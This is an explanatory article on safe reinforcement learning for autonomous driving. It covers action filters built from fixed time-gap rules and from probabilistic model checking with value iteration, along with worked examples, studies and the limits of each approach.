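# Safe reinforcement learning for driving by filtering actions: fixed rules, model checking and prediction

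## What does it mean to filter a driving agent's actions?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. When it learns to drive this way, engineers do not need to specify the right manoeuvre for every traffic situation, but some of the trials will be collisions. An action filter blocks the program from executing actions that fail a safety check and lets it choose among the rest. Researchers often call this filter a shield. The driving agent, or ego vehicle, is the learning program together with the vehicle it controls, as opposed to the other road users.

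### A left turn as a learning problem

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a junction without traffic lights, where the driving agent has to turn left while another car and a pedestrian may cross its path. At each time step the agent chooses one of four actions, which are accelerations: −4 m/s² (hard braking), −2 m/s² (moderate braking), 0 (constant speed) or +2 m/s². The state consists of the current position, speed, lane and intended route of the agent, the other car and the pedestrian. After each action the agent receives a reward. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a point 20 metres from the junction, and negative for a collision. Each step may also carry a small penalty to discourage delay. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Learning means searching for the policy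 with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

States, actions, rewards and a transition model make up a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) describes as the de facto standard for problems of this kind. The transition model gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. In the simulated junction, for instance, the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s plus a random −1, 0 or +1 m/s, so a moment later he may be standing, walking or hurrying, each with a probability of one third. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. That assumption is debatable for human drivers, and *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz,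 Shammah and Shashua, 2016) disputes it.

The agent itself need not know the transition model. In Q-learning, the algorithm behind many of the filtered agents, it estimates a Q function from experience: Q(s, a) is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm corrects its estimate:

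Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for moderate braking is 0.50, the step has a reward of −0.01, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 0.80, and γ is 0.9. The target value is then −0.01 + 0.72 = 0.71, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 0.50 to 0.521. Over many repetitions, the value of reaching the goal spreads back to the decisions that led there.

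A table of Q values works only for a limited number of states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the Q value of each action. For the left turn, Bouton and colleagues trained a network of three layers with 32 nodes each, small by current standards, for one million steps.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong. The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate.

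### Why trial and error needs a filter

With four accelerations and ε = 0.1, the agent picks +2 m/s² at random in one step out of forty. Over a 20-step crossing, the chance of at least one such random acceleration is about 40%, whether or not someone is on the crosswalk. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such exploration blind to risk. They add that no improvement to pure trial and error would fix this, because an agent without outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad.

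Driving agents often train in a simulator, where a crash only wastes computing time. Crashes become physically dangerous when training continues on a road. Even after training in simulation, the finished policy may still cause collisions, although its random actions are switched off.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why penalising collisions heavily is not an adequate way to prevent them. Suppose ordinary runs earn a reward between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. A policy that has an accident with probability p loses only p × r in expectation. With r = 100 and one accident in 10,000 runs, the loss is 0.01, which a reckless policy can offset by completing its overtaking manoeuvres slightly more often. To hold accidents to a probability p, the designer must set r far above 1/p. In their example p is 10⁻⁹, so the penalty must be far more than a billion.

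Such a penalty makes learning extremely noisy. The variance of the total reward grows roughly as p × r², and almost all of it comes from events that the agent hardly ever meets. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes the same point about deep learning in general, which is that when only a tiny share of the data is informative, the estimated direction in which to adjust the network has a large variance and can mislead training. A better algorithm can reduce the noise to some extent, but a learner that maximises expected reward still needs on the order of 1/p runs before it experiences an accident.

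Bouton and colleagues trained an unfiltered agent to make a left turn in simulation, with collision penalties between 1 and 5. It collided in 0.96% of 10,000 test runs with both a car and a pedestrian. A filtered agent had no collisions but took longer to cross, averaging 28 steps against 22. The comparison slightly favors the filter, because its transition model described the same simulated traffic as the test. Raising the penalty to 5 did not make the unfiltered agent match the filtered one, because the car stayed where it was. Ignoring discounting and step costs, attempting to cross with a penalty of 5 has a positive expected reward only if fewer than one attempt in six ends in a collision. An agent early in training probably collides more often than that, so it does better by standing still and learns nothing about crossing.

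García and Fernández group the remedies by what they change, and some change the objective. Instead of maximising its expected return, the agent may maximise its worst-case return, the return minus a weighted measure of risk, or the return subject to a constraint. The survey illustrates the worst-case objective with two policies whose expected returns are about 311 and 310. The first can end with a return of about 44, while the second never falls below 310, so the second is better under a worst-case objective. This objective makes the agent pessimistic, since extremely unlikely disasters then determine every decision. If the objective includes the probability of ending in an error state, the agent typically has to enter such states repeatedly to estimate that probability.

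Other methods leave the objective unchanged and alter how the agent explores, using either a risk measure or outside knowledge such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice. García and Fernández concede that the two groups overlap, because changing an agent's objective also changes how it explores. A filter belongs with the exploration methods because it can leave the reward unchanged and uses outside knowledge to limit which actions the agent tries. Their survey describes such a filter, though not by that name, in work by Geramifard and colleagues, where a function classifies the agent's intended action as safe or unsafe and a teacher's action replaces an unsafe one. The category fits filters imperfectly, because a driving agent usually keeps its filter after training, when exploration is over.

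### Where the filter sits

Without a filter, the agent receives the state and chooses an action, the vehicle executes it, and the agent receives a reward and the new state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for a filter in this loop, before the agent chooses an action and after.

The filter needs a test for single actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines this test as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the filter can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The safe action set of a state contains the actions for which φ is 1. In the strict methods the paper surveys, the test may forbid a harmless action but must never allow a harmful one.

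Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose a pedestrian has stepped onto the crosswalk, and the agent's Q values are 0.8 for accelerating, 0.7 for constant speed, 0.5 for moderate braking and 0.2 for hard braking. If only the two braking actions pass the safety test, the agent compares 0.5 with 0.2 and brakes moderately. The agent still explores at random under masking, but only among the safe actions.

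With replacement, the agent first picks acceleration, the filter rejects it, and the vehicle receives a substitute. The substitute may be a fixed emergency manoeuvre (here presumably hard braking), a random safe action, or the safe action closest to the rejected one, which is again moderate braking. Krasowski and colleagues treat this last variant as a separate method, called projection.

The choice between masking and replacement is partly a matter of convenience. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that deep Q-learning and several other algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes masking simple to add. Replacement works with any algorithm because it only overwrites the output. It also takes less computation, because replacement by a fixed manoeuvre requires checking only one action at each step. Masking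 requires checking every action, which is easy for four accelerations but much harder for a continuous range of steering angles. However, a filter that intervenes only at the last moment can make driving jerky. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of oscillation at the edge of the safe region, as the agent repeatedly moves towards the boundary and the filter moves it back. The two methods also affect learning differently, because a substituted action can break the link between the agent's decision and the reward that follows.

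The filter φ can judge an action in several ways. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, group fixed rules, probabilistic model checking and prediction as modifications of the learning algorithm that restrict what the agent may explore. Fixed rules forbid an action when some measured quantity crosses a limit, for example a lane change that would leave too small a time gap (the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed of the one behind). A probabilistic model checker uses an MDP to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal without a collision after each action (its goal-reaching probability), and the filter compares this with a safety threshold. Prediction-based filters forecast how other road users will move and rule out actions that would lead to a collision. Worst-case analysis, the main concern of Krasowski and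 colleagues, computes every state that could follow from an action and allows the action only if none of them is unsafe and a safe continuation exists from each. Zhu and Zhao classify the proposal of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues as a combination of learning with traditional methods, because the learned part sets only goals, such as a target speed or which car to let pass, and a conventional planner with hard constraints turns them into a path.

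### What every filter needs

Every approach needs a definition of harm. A car can satisfy a rule against all collisions by never moving off. Bouton and colleagues instead required the car to reach its goal without colliding on the way. A car waiting at a red light cannot prevent a collision from behind, so designers often use a weaker definition, which Krasowski and colleagues call legal or passive safety. Under this definition, unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count against the agent.

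A filter also needs a model of other road users, because whether an acceleration is safe can depend on whether another driver yields. The model can be a table of probabilities, a forecast of trajectories or just a limit on how hard others can accelerate. Even a fixed time gap implies an assumption about how suddenly the car ahead might brake.

A filter also has a time horizon, the stretch of future over which it checks for harm. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. At 15 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop. A filter that checked only the next second would allow constant speed until the edge was 15 metres away, when no action would help. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that an event with a small probability at every step becomes certain over unlimited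 time, so a filter that works with probabilities often counts only a fixed number of steps. Bouton and colleagues needed no such limit because their task ends at the goal.

Finally, the safe action set may be empty, perhaps because another driver has done something the model gave a very low probability. The vehicle then needs a fallback action. With a single car or pedestrian to avoid, Bouton and colleagues used the action with the highest probability of reaching the goal, even though that probability was below the threshold. When both were present, they used hard braking, which they describe as always safe in that scenario, though it would not be safe on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

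## Can fixed rules, such as a minimum time gap, decide which actions are safe?

The simplest action filter is a short list of prohibitions that an engineer writes before training starts. Some depend only on the road layout. A car in the leftmost lane can't move left, so Xu, Chen and Wang (2023) remove that action before their lane-changing agent, DRNet, chooses the best remaining one. *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method* (2020) describes a similar mask for an ambulance or fire engine. If the agent's preferred action would take the vehicle off the road or above the speed limit, the filter rejects it and the agent takes the action with the next-highest Q value. Such rules are hard to get wrong, and they shorten training because the agent doesn't have to learn these limits by trial and error.

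Rules about other vehicles need more thought. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) combines three masks for an agent that merges into traffic. The first keeps acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) within feasible ranges, the second enforces the speed limit, and the third keeps a safe distance to the car in front. The agent can take an action only if all three masks allow it. The first two masks need only the vehicle's data and the road's speed limit, but the third requires somebody to decide what distance is safe.

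Engineers usually express that distance as a time. A car driving at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind another, has a time gap of 1 second, whatever the speed of the car in front. The time to collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the two cars approach each other. If the car in front drives at 20 m/s, the distance shrinks by 10 metres every second and the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the car behind is no faster than the car in front, the time to collision is infinite.

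A filter turns either measure into a rule by setting a minimum. The cutoff is abrupt, since a minimum of 1 second allows a gap of 1.01 seconds but forbids one of 0.99 seconds. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews work by Rudolf and colleagues, who soften the cutoff with fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the gap is large enough" can be partly true. Their masks apply only to lane changes, not to the agent's speed control.

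### Three early lane-changing systems

Mukadam, Cosgun and colleagues (2017), in *Tactical Decision Making for Lane Changing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called their version of this idea Q-masking. Their agent uses deep Q-learning only for tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes, and a conventional low-level controller carries them out. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the mask is applied to the network's output and removes the Q values of actions that conflict with prior knowledge, a constraint or information from the low-level controller. The restriction also made training faster.

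Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that what appears to be the same system was tested in a simulation with no car dynamics and no controller for sideways movement. They think this may explain why a simple reward was enough to get fair results. The omission matters for the filter too, because a lane change that takes no time needs a gap only at one instant, whereas a real one takes several seconds, during which the gap can close.

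Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, also used deep Q-learning. Their agent drove on simulated highways with any number of lanes, and its goal was to stay close to a desired speed by changing lanes sensibly. It received only 13 numbers describing the traffic, which kept learning fast. Formal safety verification, a check against a mathematically stated condition, let only safe actions through. The agent learned the task without causing a collision and outperformed a complex rule-based driver. Zhu and Zhao group this filter with Q-masking, under prior knowledge and constraints. That is compatible with calling it formal verification, because the filter runs the same kind of comparison whether the minimum distance is a rule of thumb or an engineer derived it from assumptions about braking and reaction times.

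In the third system, described in *Learning faster to perform autonomous lane changes by constructing maneuvers* (Liu, Brännström and colleagues, 2019), the agent chooses among "semantic" actions, which are manoeuvres that would mean something to a human driver. The designers build each one from reference values that the low-level controllers then follow. The filter removes unsafe manoeuvres from the Markov decision process in advance, which leaves the agent the still substantial task of learning to deal with the surrounding traffic. Liu and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate human demonstrations, which improved both its initial performance and its later learning. This suggests that ruling out unsafe manoeuvres does little to teach an agent how to drive well.

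Combining learning with fixed rules can work better than the rules alone, though. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared a rule-constrained deep Q-network with the rules alone and with the network alone, and the combination beat both. The evaluation used only ten runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but Mirchevska and colleagues' result against a rule-based driver also suggests that learning helps.

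### How a time-gap rule fails

Suppose a rule lets the ego vehicle change lanes only if the vehicle behind it in the new lane will have a time gap of at least 1 second. If that vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind the spot the ego vehicle enters, the gap is exactly 1 second and the rule allows the change.

If the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s, the follower closes in at 10 m/s. The follower's driver takes 1 second to react, which uses up 10 of the 30 metres between them. Removing a speed difference Δv within a distance d requires braking at Δv² / 2d, so the follower must brake at 100 / 40 = 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If the ego vehicle is driving at only 10 m/s, the follower closes in at 20 m/s and has 10 metres left after the driver reacts. It must then brake at 400 / 20 = 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. The rule does not include the ego vehicle's speed, so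 it allows both lane changes.

Time to collision includes that speed. It is 3 seconds in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so a minimum of 2 seconds correctly allows the first and rejects the second. But this rule also fails when, for example, both vehicles are driving at 30 m/s only 3 metres apart. The time to collision is then infinite, yet the follower crashes as soon as the ego vehicle brakes.

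A minimum time to collision also protects less at high closing speeds. If the time to collision is T, the closing speed is Δv and the follower needs τ seconds to react, the follower has to brake at Δv / (2(T − τ)). With T at 2 seconds and τ at 1, a closing speed of 10 m/s requires 5 m/s², and a closing speed of 20 m/s requires 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. In the second case, the vehicles are 40 metres apart and the time gap is 1.3 seconds, so a filter that applied both rules would still allow the lane change.

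An engineer can fix this by basing the rule on how hard the follower must brake. The rule then allows a lane change only if the distance is at least τΔv + Δv² / 2b, where τ is the follower's reaction time, Δv is the speed difference and b is the hardest braking considered acceptable for the follower. With b at 3 m/s² and τ at 1 second, an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s needs 27 metres and is allowed to change lanes, but at 10 m/s it needs 87 metres and is not. However, the result now depends on an assumption about the follower's reaction time. If the follower takes 2 seconds to react, the first lane change needs 37 metres and is also rejected.

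### Joining a platoon

Recent systems still use fixed thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) applies them to platoons, lines of automated vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. The simulated highway has an inner lane for platoons only and an outer lane where half the vehicles have human drivers. The agent controls an automated vehicle in the outer lane that has to join the back of a platoon. Every half second, the agent either changes lanes or picks one of five accelerations between −2 and +2 m/s².

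The filter acts after the agent has chosen an action. It allows a lane change only if the time to collision is at least 2 seconds, both with the platoon's last vehicle and with the leader of the next platoon behind. For a change of speed, the time to collision must be at least 1 second with the vehicles ahead and behind in the outer lane. If the test fails, the vehicle stops trying to join the platoon.

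Yin and colleagues also used the same two thresholds as penalties in the reward, so discouraging risky actions can be compared with blocking them. They trained agents with deep Q-learning (DQN), double deep Q-learning (DDQN), which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate Q values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. PPO did best with the penalties, completing more than 97.5% of its joins at every traffic level, with collisions in fewer than 1%. Agents trained without the penalties collided more often. Yin and colleagues added the filter to these agents, and only during testing. The table gives the results with the filter for traffic of 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane and between 500 and 2,000 in the other.

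| Algorithm | Successful joins | Abandoned | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6–93.7% | 6.1–8.3% | 0.0% |
| DDQN | 95.5–97.1% | 2.8–4.3% | 0.0% |
| PPO | 94.4–96.9% | 2.8–5.2% | 0.0–0.1% |

Yin and colleagues report a collision rate below 0.001, which rounds to 0.0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of algorithm and traffic. With the filter, vehicles abandoned the manoeuvres that would have ended in collisions, along with a small share of joins that would have succeeded, though with less than 2 seconds to a collision. For PPO, replacing the penalties with the filter removed nearly all collisions and reduced successful joins by up to about three percentage points. That looks like a good trade-off in a platoon lane, where a vehicle that gives up can stay where it is and try again later, but giving up is itself dangerous on a slip road that is about to end.

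The thresholds probably work partly because every vehicle in the platoon lane is automated and can respond almost at once. With no reaction time, a follower closing at 20 m/s with a time to collision of 2 seconds must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a crash. A human who takes a second to react would have to brake twice as hard. The 1-second threshold in the outer lane is more worrying, because a human follower with the same reaction time would hit the vehicle ahead before starting to brake. These tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance that has no reaction delay in its basic form.

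### Three gaps for a heavy truck

A truck needs more careful rules than a car because it is slow to move out of the way. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, simulate a 44-tonne truck with a semitrailer on a three-lane highway. It accelerates at no more than 0.1 m/s² and takes 4 seconds to change lanes. A PPO agent chooses among eight actions, including changing lanes, raising or lowering the desired speed by 1 m/s, and setting a desired time gap of 1, 2 or 3 seconds to the vehicle ahead. The filter masks lane changes that would leave the road or that fail any of three gap checks. It gives each masked action a large negative score, so the agent has almost no chance of choosing it.

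The checks follow the truck through the manoeuvre. At a sideways speed of 0.8 m/s in a lane 3.2 metres wide, a truck 2.5 metres wide starts to enter the new lane after about 0.4 seconds and leaves the old one completely after about 3.6. The gap to the vehicle ahead in the old lane must be large enough until the truck has left it. In the new lane, the gap to the vehicle ahead must suffice both on entry and after the full 4 seconds, and the gap to the vehicle behind must suffice on entry. For each pair of vehicles the required distance is

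s = s₀ + Tv + vΔv / 2√(ab)

where v is the speed of the vehicle behind, Δv is how much faster it is than the one in front, s₀ is a minimum distance at standstill, T is a time gap, a is the maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The first two terms amount to a time-gap rule. The third, from the Intelligent Driver Model, adds distance when the vehicle behind is catching up, which is what the simple rule lacked.

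For the follower at 30 m/s in the earlier example, illustrative values of 2 metres, 1 second, 1 m/s² and 2 m/s² give a required distance of 138 metres if the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and 244 metres if it drives at 10 m/s. With 30 metres available, the filter rejects both lane changes. The first would have needed only firm braking from the follower, so the formula rules out some manoeuvres that would have ended well. It describes comfortable driving and keeps the ego vehicle from relying on the follower's cooperation.

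Pathare and colleagues tested the filter's effect by training again without it. Their method produces many policies that prioritize safety, energy and time differently, and they keep only those that have no collisions in five test trips. Fewer policies met that standard without the filter, which suggests that the filter helps. But five trips are a weak test, because a policy that crashes on one trip in eight would pass about half the time. They also do not report collision rates with and without the filter, so the number of crashes it prevents is unknown.

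Both 2026 studies use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that can apply its own safety rules. The emergency-vehicle agent mentioned earlier deliberately relies on a SUMO setting for its second mask, which blocks lane changes that would cause a collision or breach the simulator's safety gap. An agent trained with such a setting depends on a filter that it would not have on a real road unless somebody built one.

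### What rules offer and what they miss

A gap rule takes only a few arithmetic operations on a few distances and speeds, so a filter can check every action at every step. Zhu and Zhao point out that the probabilistic model checker Bouton and colleagues use needs a full transition model and a state space divided into discrete cells. A gap rule needs neither and works directly with continuous positions and speeds.

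Anyone can also read a rule and look for mistakes, which would be almost impossible to find in the weights of a neural network. The truck study's printed formulas, for example, measure all distances between front bumpers and never subtract the length of a vehicle. When the filter checks the gap to the car behind, it therefore counts the truck and its trailer as free road. With both vehicles at 20 m/s and the illustrative values above, the required distance is 22 metres. A truck about 16 metres long would leave only 6 metres clear, a time gap of 0.3 seconds. The program may correct for this, or the standstill distance may be large enough to cover it.

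Fixed gap rules are harder to apply in heavy traffic. At 2,000 vehicles an hour, a vehicle passes every 1.8 seconds on average. At 25 m/s, the vehicles' front bumpers are then 45 metres apart, which leaves 40 metres of clear road between cars 5 metres long. An ego vehicle of the same length that must keep a 1-second gap on both sides needs 55 metres, so the agent has to wait for an unusually large space. Human drivers solve this by edging over until somebody lets them in. Bae, Saxena and colleagues argue in *Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control* that in such traffic there is no "safe" area to merge into without interacting with the other drivers, so their controller accounts for how those drivers are likely to respond. A fixed gap rule cannot do this, since it gives the same result whether the driver behind is slowing down to make room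 or speeding up to close the gap.

The truck's rule does look ahead, but it assumes that every vehicle keeps its present speed. If the vehicle ahead in the new lane brakes at 4 m/s² for the 4 seconds of the lane change, it will be 32 metres further back than the rule assumed. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff avoid this assumption in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* by checking the planned lane change against every position that other vehicles could occupy.

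Some dangers are missing from the list. The truck's three checks cover only vehicles in its own lane and in the lane it wants to enter. On a three-lane highway, a car in the left lane and the truck in the right lane can both decide to move into the same empty space in the middle, and every check passes. The agent receives the indicator signals of nearby vehicles and might learn to hold back, but the filter does not use those signals. An engineer could add a fourth check for this case, but it would not cover a motorcycle riding between the lanes or other cases that nobody has thought of.

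A fixed rule can also allow a series of actions that ends badly, even though each action passes the rule. Suppose the truck is driving at 20 m/s, one kilometre before its exit, and moves left to overtake a column of closely spaced vehicles at 19 m/s. The gaps in the left lane are ample, so the filter allows the lane change. In the 50 seconds before the exit, the truck gains only 50 metres on the column, and its acceleration of 0.1 m/s² is too low to help much. The filter rejects every attempt to move back because the gaps between the vehicles are too small. The truck then misses its exit or, worse, slows down in the overtaking lane to wait for a space. To prevent this, the filter would have had to reject the first lane change, which it could have done only by estimating the truck's chances of getting back in time.

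## How does a model checker find the actions that can still reach the goal safely?

To reject the truck's first lane change, a filter would need the probability that the truck will get back before its exit. A probabilistic model checker can compute this kind of probability, as it does for the left-turn filter of Bouton and colleagues. It calculates the probability of reaching the goal for every action in every state once, before training. After that, the filter only looks up the stored probabilities and compares them with the safety threshold λ.

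### Defining success

The model checker needs an exact definition of success, which Bouton and colleagues write in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Each state has true-or-false labels. "Collision" is true when the ego vehicle hits another road user, and "goal" is true once it has completed the turn. LTL combines these labels with "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), and with four operators that refer to time. G p means p is true from now on, F p means p will be true at some point, and X p means p is true in the next state. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means q will be true at some point and p is true at every step before then.

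The property for the left turn is ¬collision U goal. A run in which the car waits for three steps and then crosses safely satisfies it. A run with a collision before the goal violates it, and so does a run in which the car waits forever, because "goal" never becomes true. The simpler formula G ¬collision would allow endless waiting.

LTL can also express traffic rules, including rules about the order of events, such as one that requires the car to stop at a line before it enters the junction. The car's current position and speed don't show whether it has already stopped, so the model checker adds a yes-or-no entry to the state to record this. With additions like this, the model checker can compute the probability of satisfying any LTL formula as the probability of reaching a certain set of states. The left turn needs no extra entry because a collision ends the run, so any run that reaches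 the goal has been free of collisions. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the probability of reaching a goal state.

### A junction with two states

Value iteration, the algorithm that computes this probability, starts by giving every goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then sweeps through all states and actions again and again, and recalculates each value from the previous sweep:

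P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) max P(s′, a′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The formula resembles the Q-learning update with a reward of 1 at the goal, no other rewards and no discounting. Unlike Q-learning, value iteration takes the next-state probabilities from the transition model.

For example, suppose a car in state W is waiting to turn while another car approaches. If the waiting car goes now, it reaches the goal with probability 0.97 and otherwise collides. If it waits, the road is clear at the next step with probability 0.5, and otherwise the car stays in W. Once the road is clear, going always reaches the goal.

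| Sweep | "Go" in W | "Wait" in W | "Go" on the clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.9925 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.99625 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |

After the first sweep, "wait" has the value 0, because W and the clear road both had the value 0 before that sweep. On the second sweep its value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.985, which corresponds to waiting once and then going whether or not the road is clear. On the third it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.985 = 0.9925. Each further sweep allows one more step of waiting and halves the distance to 1. The value approaches 1 because a car that waits as long as necessary will eventually get a clear road.

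With λ = 0.99, the filter therefore forbids "go" in W and allows "wait". With λ = 0.95 it allows both, and the agent's choice depends on the rewards. Suppose the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −0.05 for each step, which are all values within the range that Bouton and colleagues tried. Without discounting, going at once earns 0.97 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.89 on average. Waiting for a clear road takes three steps on average, including the crossing, so it earns 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. An agent that has learned these values correctly will accept a 3% risk of a crash to save two steps, unless the threshold prevents it.

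### When to stop sweeping

The values may never settle completely, so the program has to stop at some point. PRISM and Storm, two probabilistic model checkers, use value iteration by default, and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that such programs typically stop once the values barely change from one sweep to the next. But a small change doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose the road in the example clears with a probability of only 0.001 per step. The true value of "wait" is still 1, but on the third sweep the computed value rises only from 0.97003 to 0.97006. A program set to stop when changes fall below 0.0001 would then report 0.97.

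Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) give an example in *Optimistic Value Iteration* in which a tolerance of 0.05 leaves an error of 0.08. They also point out that the values start at 0 and approach the true probability from below. Stopping early may therefore make the left-turn filter forbid a good action, but it won't make the filter allow a bad one. If a filter instead put an upper limit on the probability of a collision, stopping early would make actions look safer than they are, because value iteration would approach that probability from below too.

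One remedy is interval iteration, which runs a second calculation that starts at 1 and works downwards. The true value lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close together. This is harder when the car can stand still. If the road in W never cleared, "wait" would always lead back to W. W's value in the second calculation would then stay at 1, although the car's best option would be to go, which succeeds with probability 0.97. The program has to find such loops beforehand and collapse each into a single state. Hartmanns and Kaminski avoid this step by running ordinary value iteration, guessing an upper bound from the result, and checking the guess with further sweeps.

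A program can contain errors even when the method it implements is correct. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, mention a published algorithm with a small omission that affects only one of 78 benchmark models, and an existing program that never finishes on some inputs. They wrote a version of interval iteration and proved it correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof covers the machine code's rounding errors as well as the mathematics, and the program is about as fast as comparable unverified ones. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds an action filter on value iteration with guaranteed error bounds. It assumes that the designer already knows the part of the transition model that matters for safety.

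### Learning inside the safe action set

The safe action set of a state s contains every action a with P(s, a) > λ. Bouton and colleagues set λ to 0.9999. Their agent chooses from this set by the ε-greedy rule during training, and without the random choices afterwards.

P(s, a) is the probability that the agent reaches the goal safely if it takes action a and then follows the safest policy, which always chooses the action with the highest probability of success. At the next step, the agent can instead take any action that passes the filter, so λ may not limit the risk of a whole drive.

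The safe action set can become empty even if the agent has never taken a forbidden action. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.999 to a state from which success is certain, and with probability 0.001 to a state where even the best action succeeds with probability 0.91. The value of the action is 0.999 + 0.00091 = 0.99991, just high enough to pass. If the agent reaches the unlikely state, no action passes. It then follows the safest policy, which keeps its 91% chance of success, until some action passes again. The agent gathers little useful experience in such states and its Q values there are unreliable, but this does no harm because it doesn't use them to choose actions.

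### From two states to a grid

Value iteration needs a finite list of states, so Bouton and colleagues replaced the continuous positions and speeds with a grid. Positions are 2 metres apart, and speeds are 2 m/s apart for vehicles and 1 m/s apart for pedestrians. This gives 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car, which may take any of four routes, and 145 for the pedestrian. The ego vehicle and the other car have 161,772 possible combinations, the ego vehicle and the pedestrian have 29,580, and all three together would have about 23.5 million. They therefore solved the two smaller problems separately and, when both road users were present, allowed only actions that passed both filters. This simplification ignores how the car and the pedestrian affect each other.

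Between grid points, the filter uses multilinear interpolation, a weighted average in which closer grid points count for more. Suppose a car drives at 6 m/s towards a crosswalk, where a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1. Braking at 4 m/s², the car stops in 4.5 metres. The goal-reaching probability is 1 at the grid point 6 metres from the crosswalk and 0.9 at the one 4 metres away. The true probability jumps from 0.9 to 1 at 4.5 metres, but the interpolated one rises evenly between the two grid points. At 4.4 metres it is 0.92, which is too high, and at 5 metres it is 0.95, which is too low. A threshold of 0.9999 makes the filter cautious near such a jump, because an action passes only if the risky grid point has almost no weight.

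The probabilities at the grid points can also be wrong, because the vehicles' movements have to fit the grid too. If a time step lasts half a second, moderate braking at 2 m/s² slows a car from 6 to 5 m/s, which lies between the grid speeds of 4 and 6 m/s. A common solution is to give the car an equal chance of moving to 4 m/s or staying at 6 m/s. After two such steps, a real car is doing 4 m/s, but the car in the model has a one in four chance of still doing 6 m/s and a one in four chance of having slowed to 2 m/s. The grid can therefore make a certain stop look risky or an impossible one look possible. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) warns more generally that a policy may not achieve the probability computed on a grid when it runs on the real system.

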